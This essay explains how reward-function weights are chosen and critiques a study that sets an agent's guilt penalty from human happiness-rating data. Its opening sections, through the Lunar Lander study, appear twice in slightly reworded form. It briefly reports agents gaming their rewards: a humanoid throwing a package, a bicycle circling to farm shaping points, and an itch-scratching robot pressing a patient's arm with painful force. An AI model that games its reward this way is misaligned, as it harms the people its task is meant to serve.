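# Setting reward functions for artificial agents from human behavioural and brain data

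## Where the numbers in a reward function come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and with practice it shifts towards actions that bring a larger total reward. A human designer normally writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. It usually has several terms. A walking robot, for example, might gain points for moving forward and lose points for wasting energy. The designer also has to give each term a weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. One recent proposal is to take some of these weights from experiments on people, so that an agent would, for instance, count harm to a partner as heavily as human volunteers did in a laboratory.

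### Agent, policy, reward and return

Consider a two-player game in which only one player, the agent, makes decisions. In each round the agent can share, which gives both players 10 points, or grab, which gives the agent 16 points and the partner 4. Suppose for now that the agent's reward is its own payoff.

A policy is a rule, such as "always grab" or "share nine times out of ten", that fixes how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is typically a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, three rounds of grabbing bring 16 + 14.4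 + 12.96 = 43.36 and three rounds of sharing bring 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, so the agent learns to grab.

If one rule changes, so that the partner leaves for good after the first grab, then grabbing at once brings a total of only 16. The best policy is to share twice and grab in the last round, for a return of 31.96. This agent shares in two rounds out of three, although its reward function contains nothing about the partner. An observer who saw only those two rounds might well think it had some concern for others.

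### Form and coefficient

To make the partner's losses count in their own right, the designer adds a social term:

reward = own payoff + coefficient × social term

Suppose the social term is minus the partner's shortfall, the number of points by which the partner ends up below 10, and its coefficient is w. In the one-round game, sharing is then worth 10, because there is no shortfall, and grabbing is worth 16 − 6w. If w = 0.5, grabbing is worth 13, so the agent grabs. If w = 1.5, it is worth 7, so the agent shares. The best action changes at w = 1, even though the game and the form of the reward function stay the same.

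In a single choice, w matters only in being above or below the switching point, but its size matters more over a range of choices. Suppose that grabbing always costs the partner 6 points but gains the agent 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the round. An agent with w = 0.5 shares only when the gain is 2. An agent with w = 1.5 shares in every round except the one where the gain is 10. The coefficient determines how often the agent shares, so two designers who agree about the form of the reward function can still build agents that behave in nearly opposite ways. Some differences in w have no effect here; for example, agents with w = 1.1 and w = 1.2 choose alike in all five rounds.

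Only the relative sizes of the terms affect behaviour. If the designer multiplies the whole reward by ten, sharing is worth 100 and grabbing 160 − 60w, and the agent still switches from grabbing to sharing as w passes 1. We therefore can't predict behaviour from a coefficient without knowing the unit of the rest of the reward.

### How designers usually choose the coefficients

Designers mostly choose the numbers by guessing, training an agent, watching what it does, and guessing again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on driving agents, supplemented by correspondence with the researchers. It reports that in all eight publications whose researchers described their process, they had started from a linear reward function (a weighted sum of terms) and then adjusted the weights or revised the terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. A more orderly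 method is a sweep, in which the designer trains one agent for each of several values and keeps the value that scores best. Mehta and Shah (2026) write in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* that sweeps are still typical for social terms in systems of several learning agents, where researchers carefully justify the form of a term and then sweep its magnitude.

Language models now do part of this work. In a system such as Eureka, a language model writes several candidate reward functions in code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best candidate using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that compares such systems, describes one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The best of eight candidates produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The paper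 also reports diminishing returns from further rounds and suggests that this is probably because most of these reward functions are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly adjust coefficients. Automation has made the search faster, but these systems still search over the same kind of numbers and still need a score to compare candidates.

Tuning reward weights by task success can find good weights for whatever the success measure counts, but it can't show how much weight to give anything the measure omits, which will often include a partner's losses. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by pushing it gently. With rewards designed by Eureka, the humanoid reached the goal by throwing the package. Lee and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to making one number encode several competing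 objectives, so that too much weight on one can upset the others. In a worse case from the benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to choose reward weights by hand when the goal is clear. They asked 11 self-described reinforcement learning practitioners to choose weights for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward was a weighted sum of eight components given to the participants, such as the change in distance to the landing pad, the use of each engine, crashing and landing safely.

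Participants also watched 15 pairs of video clips of landings, with the clip preferred by a domain expert (one of the study's authors) marked in each pair. Whenever a participant tried a set of weights, the software showed the return each clip would earn under those weights. Six of the participants also saw an alignment score, from −1 to 1, which measures how closely the weights' ranking of the clips matches the expert's. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted successful landings over 125 test episodes.

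Agents trained on weights from the group with the score landed successfully 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). Participants with the score also reported a lighter mental workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07 on a seven-point scale. The work was still slow, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 49.6 times without it.

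The groups were small, and the averages hide large differences between participants. Four of the five participants without the score produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that landed 99.2% of the time, so the group's 20% average comes entirely from one person. Of the six participants with the score, three produced agents that landed at least 99% of the time, and the other three had rates of 60%, 17% and zero. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain. I think the individual weights that Muslimani and colleagues print are better evidence than the averages that coefficients matter.

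## Where the numbers in a reward function come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to favour actions that bring larger totals. A human designer normally writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. It usually has several terms. A walking robot, for example, might gain points for moving forward and lose points for wasting energy. The designer also decides how much weight each term gets. One recent proposal is to take some of these weights from experiments on people, so that an agent would, for instance, count harm to a partner as heavily as human volunteers did in a laboratory.

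### Agent, policy, reward and return

One example is a two-player game in which only one player, the agent, makes decisions. In each round the agent can share, which gives both players 10 points, or grab, which gives the agent 16 points and the partner 4. For now, the agent's reward is only its own payoff.

A policy is a rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation, such as "always grab" or "share nine times out of ten". The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is typically a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, three rounds of grabbing bring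 16 + 14.4 + 12.96 = 43.36 and three rounds of sharing bring 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, so the agent learns to grab.

If one rule changes, so that the partner leaves for good after the first grab, an agent that grabs at once gets 16 and then nothing. The best policy over three rounds is to share twice and grab at the end, for a return of 31.96. An agent following this policy shares in two of the three rounds even though its reward function contains nothing about the partner. An observer who saw only those two rounds might well think it had some concern for others.

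### Form and coefficient

To make the partner's losses count in their own right, the designer adds a social term:

reward = own payoff + coefficient × social term

Let the social term be minus the partner's shortfall, the number of points by which the partner ends up below 10, and let w be its coefficient. In a one-round game, sharing is then worth 10, because there is no shortfall, and grabbing is worth 16 − 6w. The agent grabs when w = 0.5, because grabbing is worth 13, and shares when w = 1.5, because grabbing is worth only 7. The best action changes from grabbing to sharing as w rises past 1, even though the functional form (subtract something when the partner does badly) stays the same.

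A single choice depends only on whether w is above or below the switching point, but a set of choices with different switching points depends on w more finely. Suppose that grabbing always reduces the partner's score by 6 points but gains the agent 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the round. An agent with w = 0.5 shares only when the gain is 2. An agent with w = 1.5 shares in every round except the one where the gain is 10. So two designers who agree on the form of the reward function can still build agents that choose differently in three of the five rounds. Some differences in w have no effect here, however. Agents with w = 1.1 and w = 1.2 make the same choices in all five rounds.

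The agent's behaviour depends only on the relative size of the terms in the reward. If the designer multiplies the whole reward by ten, sharing is worth 100 and grabbing is worth 160 − 60w, so the agent still switches from grabbing to sharing at w = 1. Predicting behaviour from a coefficient therefore requires knowing the units of the rest of the reward.

### How designers usually choose the coefficients

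Designers mostly guess the numbers, train an agent, watch what it does, and guess again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents. For all eight publications whose design process was described, the researchers had started with a linear reward function (a weighted sum of terms), then adjusted the weights or revised the terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably. In a sweep, which is more orderly, the designer trains one agent for each of several values and keeps the value that scores best. According to Mehta and Shah's *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), sweeps are still typical for social terms in systems of several learning agents, where researchers carefully justify the form of a term and then sweep its magnitude.

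Language models now do part of this work. In a system such as Eureka, a language model writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best candidate based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that compares such systems, describes one round of Eureka on a task where a robot must press a button. Agents trained on the eight candidates had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The benchmark also found diminishing returns from further rounds. The paper's likely explanation is that most of these reward functions are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly adjust coefficients. Automation has made the search faster, but these systems still search over the same kind of numbers and still need a score to compare candidates.

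Tuning by task success can find good weights for whatever the success measure counts, but it gives no guidance on how much to weigh what the measure leaves out, which will often include a partner's losses. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by pushing it gently. With rewards designed by Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to its target. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a worse case, in which a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

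Choosing reward weights by hand is hard even when the goal is clear. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* with 11 self-described reinforcement learning practitioners. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight components, and the participants chose the weights.

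Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips of landing attempts and learned which clip in each pair a domain expert (one of the study's authors) preferred. Whenever a participant tried a set of weights, the software showed the return each clip would earn with those weights. Six participants also saw an alignment score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the weights' ranking of the clips matches the expert's. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and counted successful landings over 125 test episodes.

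Agents trained on weights from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for those trained on weights from the group without it (p = 0.042). Participants with the score also reported a lighter mental workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07 on a seven-point scale. The work was still slow, with participants adjusting their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 49.6 times without it.

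With so few people the averages hide a good deal. Four of the five participants without the score produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that landed 99.2% of the time, so the group's 20% is one person's success divided by five. With the score, three participants reached 99% or more, one reached 60%, one 17% and one zero. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain. The weights themselves are more instructive. Here are two participants who made almost the same choices:

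| Component | Participant without the score | Participant with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine in use | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine in use | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment score of the weights | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Successful landings | 0% | 100% |

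The two reward functions had the same weights for approaching the pad, touching down, crashing and landing safely, yet one agent always landed and the other never did. The engine penalties may partly explain the difference. A penalty of 0.1 looks negligible beside a reward of 10, but the agent incurs the penalty at every step with an engine running and receives the 10 only once. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts made this kind of mistake. They tended to judge single steps on their merits, although the agent maximises the cumulative total. The weights that failed also had the higher alignment score, so a high score doesn't guarantee success either.

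The successful participants' weights differed widely. Among the four whose agents landed at least 99% of the time, the weight on distance ranged from twice the weight on safe landing to a hundredth of it. Landing success rules out many sets of weights, but a wide range still works, and the task provides no basis for calling one of them correct.

### Reward shaping

Designers also add terms to a reward function to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may explore for a very long time before receiving it. Adding extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, can guide the agent.

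Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a short path. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. With no discounting, it can collect more points by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm, whose 1998 work Klassen quotes, saw something similar in practice. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

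The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might stand for how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is then

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

A bonus of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The agent gains each state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Over the whole run, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. On Klassen's path, a step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back now loses an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before shaping.

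A social penalty cannot be potential-based if the designer means it to change what the agent does. In the one-round game, sharing and grabbing both lead from the same start to the same end, so a potential-based bonus adds the same number to each, and grabbing keeps its lead of 6 points whatever Φ is. To make the agent share, the penalty has to apply to grabbing but not to sharing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states in its abstract that any added reward that is not potential-based may lead to policies that are suboptimal for the original task, unless one assumes more about the environment. That departure from the original task is the purpose of a social penalty, but it means that the theorem offers no protection against a badly chosen w, and how far behaviour changes depends on the value the designer picks.

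### The proposal as an argument

If task success cannot determine the weight on a partner's losses and the designer's intuition is unreliable, a measurement might do better. Mehta and Shah, who scaled a guilt penalty from people's happiness ratings, advise designers to "sweep less and measure more". The designer writes down the form of the social term, looks for an experiment that measured how strongly the corresponding motive acts in people, and uses the estimate as the coefficient. The designer doesn't need to collect new preference labels (judgments about which of two behaviours is better) or infer an entire reward function from what people do. The case for trusting this imported parameter rests on five premises.

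1. **The experiment measures the human motive in question.** Suppose a volunteer's mood drops after a partner loses money. That could be guilt, but it could also be sympathy, which the volunteer would feel whoever had made the decision.

2. **The number keeps its meaning when the designer moves it.** In the sharing game, w = 1 means that a point lost by the partner cancels a point gained by the agent. A coefficient that came out of a regression on mood ratings, or out of a game with other stakes, need not mean that.

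3. **The number is precise and general enough.** An estimate that is equally compatible with 0.5 and 1.5 does not settle whether the agent should share or grab. It also has to hold beyond the particular volunteers and the particular task that produced it.

4. **A learner given the number behaves as people do, and for the same reason.** The agent whose partner could walk away shared in two rounds out of three with no social term at all. A match in behaviour can have the wrong cause, and it may then disappear as soon as the situation changes.

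5. **Human behaviour is the right target.** People may feel too little guilt in some situations and too much in others, and a designer may have good reasons to want an agent that is more considerate than the average volunteer. An experiment can establish what people do, but the step from there to what the agent should do needs a separate argument.

The proposal needs all five to replace tuning altogether. A designer who only wants a sensible starting value for a sweep can use a rougher number, because later adjustment can correct it, but she then needs another standard for deciding when to stop adjusting.

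## A guilt penalty scaled from human data

Mehta and Shah applied the proposal to one emotion, guilt. Using happiness ratings from an experiment in which people's choices could cost a partner money, they estimated how much worse the partner's bad luck felt to someone who had caused it. They then weighted a partner's losses by that number in the reward function of artificial agents. After training, the agents chose the safe option almost as often as the people had.

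### The human experiment

Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a safe amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. For example, they might choose between 20 cents for certain and a lottery that paid either 56 cents or nothing. In the Solo condition, participants chose only for themselves. In the Social condition, they chose for themselves and a partner, and in the Partner condition, the partner chose for both. When a lottery involved two people, the computer drew separately for each, so one could get 56 cents and the other nothing.

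Each session had 20 gain trials, 20 loss trials and 20 mixed trials. Gain trials looked like the example above. On loss trials people chose between a sure loss and a lottery that cost them either nothing or a larger amount. On mixed trials the safe option was zero and the lottery brought either a gain or a loss.

People feel guilt more readily towards someone they like, so each participant first met the partner for about 15 minutes. They played a drawing game in which one player drew blindfolded while the other gave instructions. This seems to have worked, since participants on average rated their partners above 8 out of 10 for qualities such as honesty and sociability. The researchers didn't tell participants that an algorithm made the partner's choices, taking the lottery whenever the lottery's expected value (the average of its two outcomes) was higher than the safe amount.

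After every second trial, participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?" by moving a cursor along a scale with 100 positions. Forty people did the task outside a brain scanner and another 44 did it inside one. Mehta and Shah used the public dataset from the scanner experiment, with 40 participants.

In both groups, a low outcome for the partner reduced the participant's happiness more when the participant had chosen the lottery. Gädeke and colleagues report the size of this effect in their appendix, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. In one of the simpler regressions for the scanner group, a low outcome for the partner instead of a high one reduced the participant's happiness by 0.20 if the partner had chosen and by 0.49 if the participant had, a difference of 0.29. The researchers' preferred regression puts this difference at 0.33 for the scanner group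 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.56) and 0.37 for the other group (0.16 to 0.58). They use the term "guilt effect" for a comparison of low outcomes alone. In the simpler regression, participants in the scanner were 0.38 less happy after a low outcome for the partner if they had made the choice themselves. When the partner's outcome was high, it made no clear difference who had chosen.

### Whether the effect is guilt

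Nobody asked the participants what emotion they felt. After a reviewer raised this, Gädeke and colleagues acknowledged that the drop in happiness could also reflect empathy, a feeling of failure or bad luck. They still favour guilt as the explanation because the pattern fits a game theory definition of guilt as feeling bad for letting someone down.

The Partner condition deals with part of this worry. Subtracting one condition from the other removes ordinary sympathy, which doesn't depend on who chose, but leaves other feelings that come with having chosen, such as regret or embarrassment at a bad choice.

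The size of the losses is a less obvious problem. The algorithm took only lotteries with a better expected value than the safe option, so on loss trials its gambles could cost a player at most 1.82 times the sure loss. Participants could take any lottery, including ones that could cost five times the sure loss. A "low outcome" may therefore have been worse, on average, after a participant's choice than after the algorithm's, and some of the extra unhappiness may reflect more money lost.

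Gädeke and colleagues also fitted models that account for the amounts by using the partner's prediction error, which is the difference between what the partner received and the lottery's expected value. If responsibility matters, these errors should affect the participant's happiness more after the participant's own choices. They did in the group outside the scanner (p = 0.033), but the difference was not statistically significant in the scanner group (p = 0.16). The models support the broader claim that people care about what their choices do to a partner, because the weight on the partner's prediction errors after the participant's own choices was clearly above zero in both groups. The evidence that responsibility has an additional effect is weaker once the amounts are included, particularly in the group whose data Mehta and Shah used.

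### From ratings to a weight

Mehta and Shah ran their own regression on the scanner data. Participants rated their happiness after every second trial, so each change in rating covers two trials. For each change, Mehta and Shah counted the outcomes of each type, such as a bad outcome for the partner after the participant's choice ("Social-negative") or after the partner's choice ("Partner-negative"). The regression estimates how much one outcome of each type changes the rating. It includes a separate baseline for each person, so stable differences between people don't affect the estimates.

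The guilt weight is the Partner-negative coefficient minus the Social-negative coefficient. If a partner's bad outcome changes the rating by −2 when the partner chose and by −3 when the participant chose, the weight is −2 − (−3) = 1. A positive weight means that people feel worse about a partner's bad outcome when their own choice caused it.

The actual estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 (one-sided p = 0.44), so the regression provides almost no evidence that the weight is above zero. The regression did not use the brain scans, although Mehta and Shah call the resulting agents "neurally calibrated".

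Like the guilt effect in the original analysis, their contrast compares only the partner's bad outcomes, according to who had chosen. Both therefore include any general effect of being the one who decides. The original regressions can cancel that effect by also comparing bad outcomes with good ones, as in the difference of 0.29, but Mehta and Shah's contrast leaves it in. This could matter because participants in the scanner were less happy when they had to choose, whatever the outcome, so some of the guilt weight could be a dislike of making decisions. Mehta and Shah's regression also counts outcomes but not their amounts, so the problem of unequal losses remains.

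Next, Mehta and Shah put the number into the reward of an artificial agent that decides for itself and a partner:

decider's reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is the amount by which the partner's payout falls below the lottery's expected value. It is zero if the partner gets more than that or if the agent plays safe. If a lottery pays 43 or 13, its expected value is 28, and a partner who gets 13 has a shortfall of 15. With w = 1.118, the agent loses 16.77 points of reward.

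In the regression, w is a difference in happiness per bad outcome. Mehta and Shah use the same number in the reward, without a conversion, as the penalty per point of the partner's shortfall.

The subtraction also removes sympathy, which should affect choices. A person deciding whether to gamble with a partner's money may hesitate both out of sympathy if the partner loses and out of guilt for having caused the loss. In the simpler regression by Gädeke and colleagues, the partner's low outcome reduced happiness by 0.49 when the participant had chosen, and only 0.29 of that depended on having made the choice. An agent meant to choose as people do would presumably need both. Subtracting sympathy makes sense for measuring guilt, but the resulting weight is too small for predicting what people will do.

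### The rule the agents should learn

We can work out the best policy for this reward without training an agent. The safe option pays c. The lottery has expected value m and pays m + s or m − s with equal probability, where the half-spread s is half the distance between the two outcomes.

If the decider takes the lottery, its own expected payoff is m. Half the time the partner gets m − s and has a shortfall of s, and the other half there is no shortfall. The expected penalty is therefore w × s/2, and the lottery is worth

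m − w × s/2

Playing safe is worth c. An agent that cares only about its expected reward, which is called risk-neutral, should therefore play safe whenever

m − c < w × s/2

The left-hand side is the lottery's average advantage over the safe payoff. The right-hand side is the threshold, the smallest advantage at which the agent will gamble. An agent with w = 0 gambles whenever the lottery is better on average. With s = 15, the threshold is 3.75 for w = 0.5, 7.5 for w = 1 and about 8.4 for w = 1.118.

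If the safe payoff is 20, the lottery that pays 43 or 13 is better by 8 on average. An agent with w = 1 should take the lottery, because 8 is more than 7.5, and an agent with w = 1.118 should play safe. If the half-spread is always 15, these two agents disagree only when the lottery's average advantage is between 7.5 and 8.4.

The penalty grows with the spread of the lottery, as it does in ordinary risk aversion. An agent that cared nothing about its partner but disliked variation in its own payoff could follow exactly the same rule, so a high safe rate (the share of decisions in which the agent takes the sure payoff) does not by itself show concern for the partner. The people in the scanner took the lottery about as often when only their own money was at stake as when their partner's was too.

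### What the trained agents did

Mehta and Shah trained pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Each agent learned independently from its own reward. Each result comes from a single training run of 20,000 episodes with one random seed. They then tested each condition over 1,000 episodes and compared the agents' safe rate with the human rate of 0.484 in the Social condition.

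Mehta and Shah tried four weights: the one from the human data, 0 (a selfish agent), a constant of 0.5, and 1, which they call an oracle.

| Weight w | Threshold when s = 15 | Safe rate | Distance from human rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.383 | 0.4717 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.150 | 0.334 | 0.3097 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.398 | 0.086 | 0.0153 |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 0.459 | 0.025 | 0.0012 |

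The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. There are only two options here, safe and lottery, so it depends on just two numbers, the human safe rate p and the agents' safe rate q:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the selfish agents, p = 0.484 and q = 0.101. The first part is 0.484 × ln(4.792) = 0.7584 and the second is 0.516 × ln(0.574) = −0.2865. The sum is 0.4719, which matches the published 0.4717 apart from rounding in the rates.

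Mehta and Shah emphasise that the other three conditions were one to three orders of magnitude further from the human data in KL divergence. This makes the advantage of the human-derived weight sound bigger than it is, because the KL divergence between two rates that are close together and near one half is about twice the square of their difference. The agents with w = 1 differed from the human rate by 0.086 and those with w = 1.118 by 0.025, a ratio of about 3.4. Squaring that ratio gives about 12, which is close to the factor of about 13 between the published KL values.

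The measure also does not take into account which lotteries the agents accepted. An agent that ignored the payoffs and played safe at random 48.4% of the time would have a KL divergence of exactly zero, even though the people in the experiment chose the lottery more often the better it was. A stronger test would compare the choices of people and agents lottery by lottery.

### Whether the human number explains the match

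Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can quantitatively constrain the size of a social term. The best thing about their test is that they estimated the weight from happiness ratings and checked it against choices, which they hadn't used in the estimate, so the test isn't circular. It could easily have failed, because the agents would have gambled far too often if the regression had produced a weight of 0.1, and hardly at all if it had produced 10.

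The comparison with the other weights is much less convincing. The safe rate rises with w, as the threshold rule predicts, and all four rates are below the human rate. The largest weight, which happened to be the one from the human data, was therefore bound to come closest.

Mehta and Shah didn't run a finer sweep, which would have shown whether 1.118 is special, but their results give a rough idea of what it would have found. The safe rate rises by 0.248 between w = 0.5 and w = 1, or about 0.50 per unit of w, and by 0.061 between 1 and 1.118, or about 0.52 per unit. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach the human rate of 0.484 at about w = 1.17.

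On the same extrapolation, any weight between 1.118 and about 1.21 would match the human rate at least as well as the human-derived weight did. An ordinary sweep in steps of 0.1 would have included 1.2, which has a predicted safe rate of about 0.50. That is 0.017 from the human rate, while the human-derived weight was 0.025 away. Any weight from just above 1 to about 1.33 would have come closer to the human rate than all three alternatives that Mehta and Shah tried.

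These figures are approximate because they assume that a linear trend continues. Each point on the line also comes from one training run, and another seed might have given a different rate. The test episodes add sampling noise. A rate near one half, based on 1,000 independent decisions, has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gap of 0.025 is not much larger than the noise. The results do suggest that a weight somewhat above 1 suits this environment, but a sweep over weights would have found that without any human data.

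A more serious problem with comparing the two safe rates is that the agents and the people don't seem to have faced similar lotteries. How often a decider plays safe depends on the options offered as well as on w. Gädeke and colleagues list all the amounts they used, so we can apply the threshold rule to the human task. They set the lottery amounts by multiplying a base amount by one of ten numbers, chosen at random, with a different set of ten for mixed trials. Whether the rule favours the safe option depends only on this multiplier, so there are 30 cases to check.

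Take the gain trial with a safe payoff of 20 cents and a lottery between nothing and 56 cents. The lottery's expected value is 28, so its advantage is 8, and its half-spread is also 28. With w = 0.5 the threshold is 7 and the decider gambles. With w = 1.118 it is about 15.7 and the decider plays safe. The full count is as follows:

| Weight w | Safe on gain trials | Safe on loss trials | Safe on mixed trials | Overall safe rate |
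|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 7 or 8 of 10 | 3 or 4 of 10 | 40–50% |
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 1.118 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 93% |

The ranges for w = 0 arise because one multiplier in each group makes the two options equally good on average.

On the human task, a risk-neutral decider with the imported weight would play safe about 93% of the time, almost twice the participants' rate of 48.4%. A decider with no guilt (a weight of zero) would play safe 40% to 50% of the time, the closest match to the participants among the weights that Mehta and Shah tried.

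The participants may still have felt guilt. The calculation assumes a person who never makes a mistake, but real people are much less consistent. Errors pull the safe rate towards 50%, so someone averse to harming a partner could still end up near 48%. The overall rate could also hide the guilt weight of someone who likes to gamble.

However, the calculation undermines the match. Mehta and Shah's selfish agents played safe only 10.1% of the time, whereas the same rule gives at least 40% on the human task. Unless training left those agents far from their best policy, their lotteries must have been much more attractive than the ones people saw. The match between 0.459 and 0.484 therefore depends on the simulation's lotteries as well as on the weight, and it would probably disappear with the human lotteries.

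## How this differs from preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers have two well-established ways of getting a reward function from people. In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), people act, and a program works out what reward would explain their actions. Mehta and Shah point out that their transfer of a guilt weight needs no new preference labels and no IRL. The same would be only partly true of many other imported parameters, because the experimenters who estimated them were already doing small-scale IRL.

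### Preference learning, one label at a time

In preference learning, a person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. A program then searches for a reward function that makes these choices likely.

The program needs an assumption about how rewards lead to labels. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring clip A to clip B depends on the difference between their total rewards, R(A) and R(B):

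P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If the two totals are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's total is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

The one-round game from earlier, where sharing is worth 10 and grabbing is worth 16 − 6w, illustrates the effect of one label. If the program's current estimate is w = 0.5, its estimated value for grabbing is 13. A person watches a clip of each action and labels the sharing clip as better. Under the current estimate, the probability of that label was only 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047.

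The program measures its error by the loss, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that label, here 3.05. A small increase in w raises the reward difference by six times that increase, so it lowers the loss by 6 × (1 − 0.047) = 5.72 times the increase. The program therefore raises w by a small multiple of 5.72. With a multiple of 0.01, w rises from 0.5 to 0.557, and the predicted probability of the label rises from 0.047 to 0.066. If w had started at 1.5, the program would already have given the label a high probability, and the same step would have raised w by less than 0.003.

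After many labels, w settles at the value where the model's predictions match the proportion of people who prefer each clip. If 60% of people prefer the sharing clip, the best fit is w = 1.07. If everyone prefers it, a larger w always makes the labels a little more likely, so there is no best fit and the program can't measure the weight.

The reward model is usually a neural network with no separate w. In that case, the same calculation adjusts all the network's parameters at once. The designer then uses the finished model to train an agent.

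The reward function learned from preferences depends heavily on the assumed link between rewards and preference labels. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't judge a clip only by the rewards collected during it. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. Only the second car has lost points, so the standard formula, which counts only the rewards within the clip, favours the car that is about to crash.

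Knox and colleagues instead propose using regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited labels based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The standard formula doesn't guarantee this in several settings, such as when each clip shows a single step. Regret also predicted people's preferences better in a simple driving game.

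The same problem could easily arise with guilt. In two clips, an agent might take the same gamble with a partner's money and receive the same payoff itself, while the partner wins in one clip and loses in the other. People who judge the decision would have no reason to prefer either clip. A program that uses the standard formula would treat their indifference as evidence that the partner's loss doesn't matter.

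Labels also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, found that people trained to judge clips by a particular rule gave labels that followed it closely, although a follow-up found that this could fail when people had to apply the rule in a new setting. Rewording the question also affected the labels in some cases. Designers who collect new labels therefore still have to decide what the labels measure, just as they would have to decide what an experiment measured if they borrowed a coefficient from it.

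### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

IRL starts from records of what people did. The usual assumption is that people choose better courses of action more often, but not always. If a course of action has return R, then

P(course of action) = exp(β × R) / (sum of exp(β × return) over all available courses of action)

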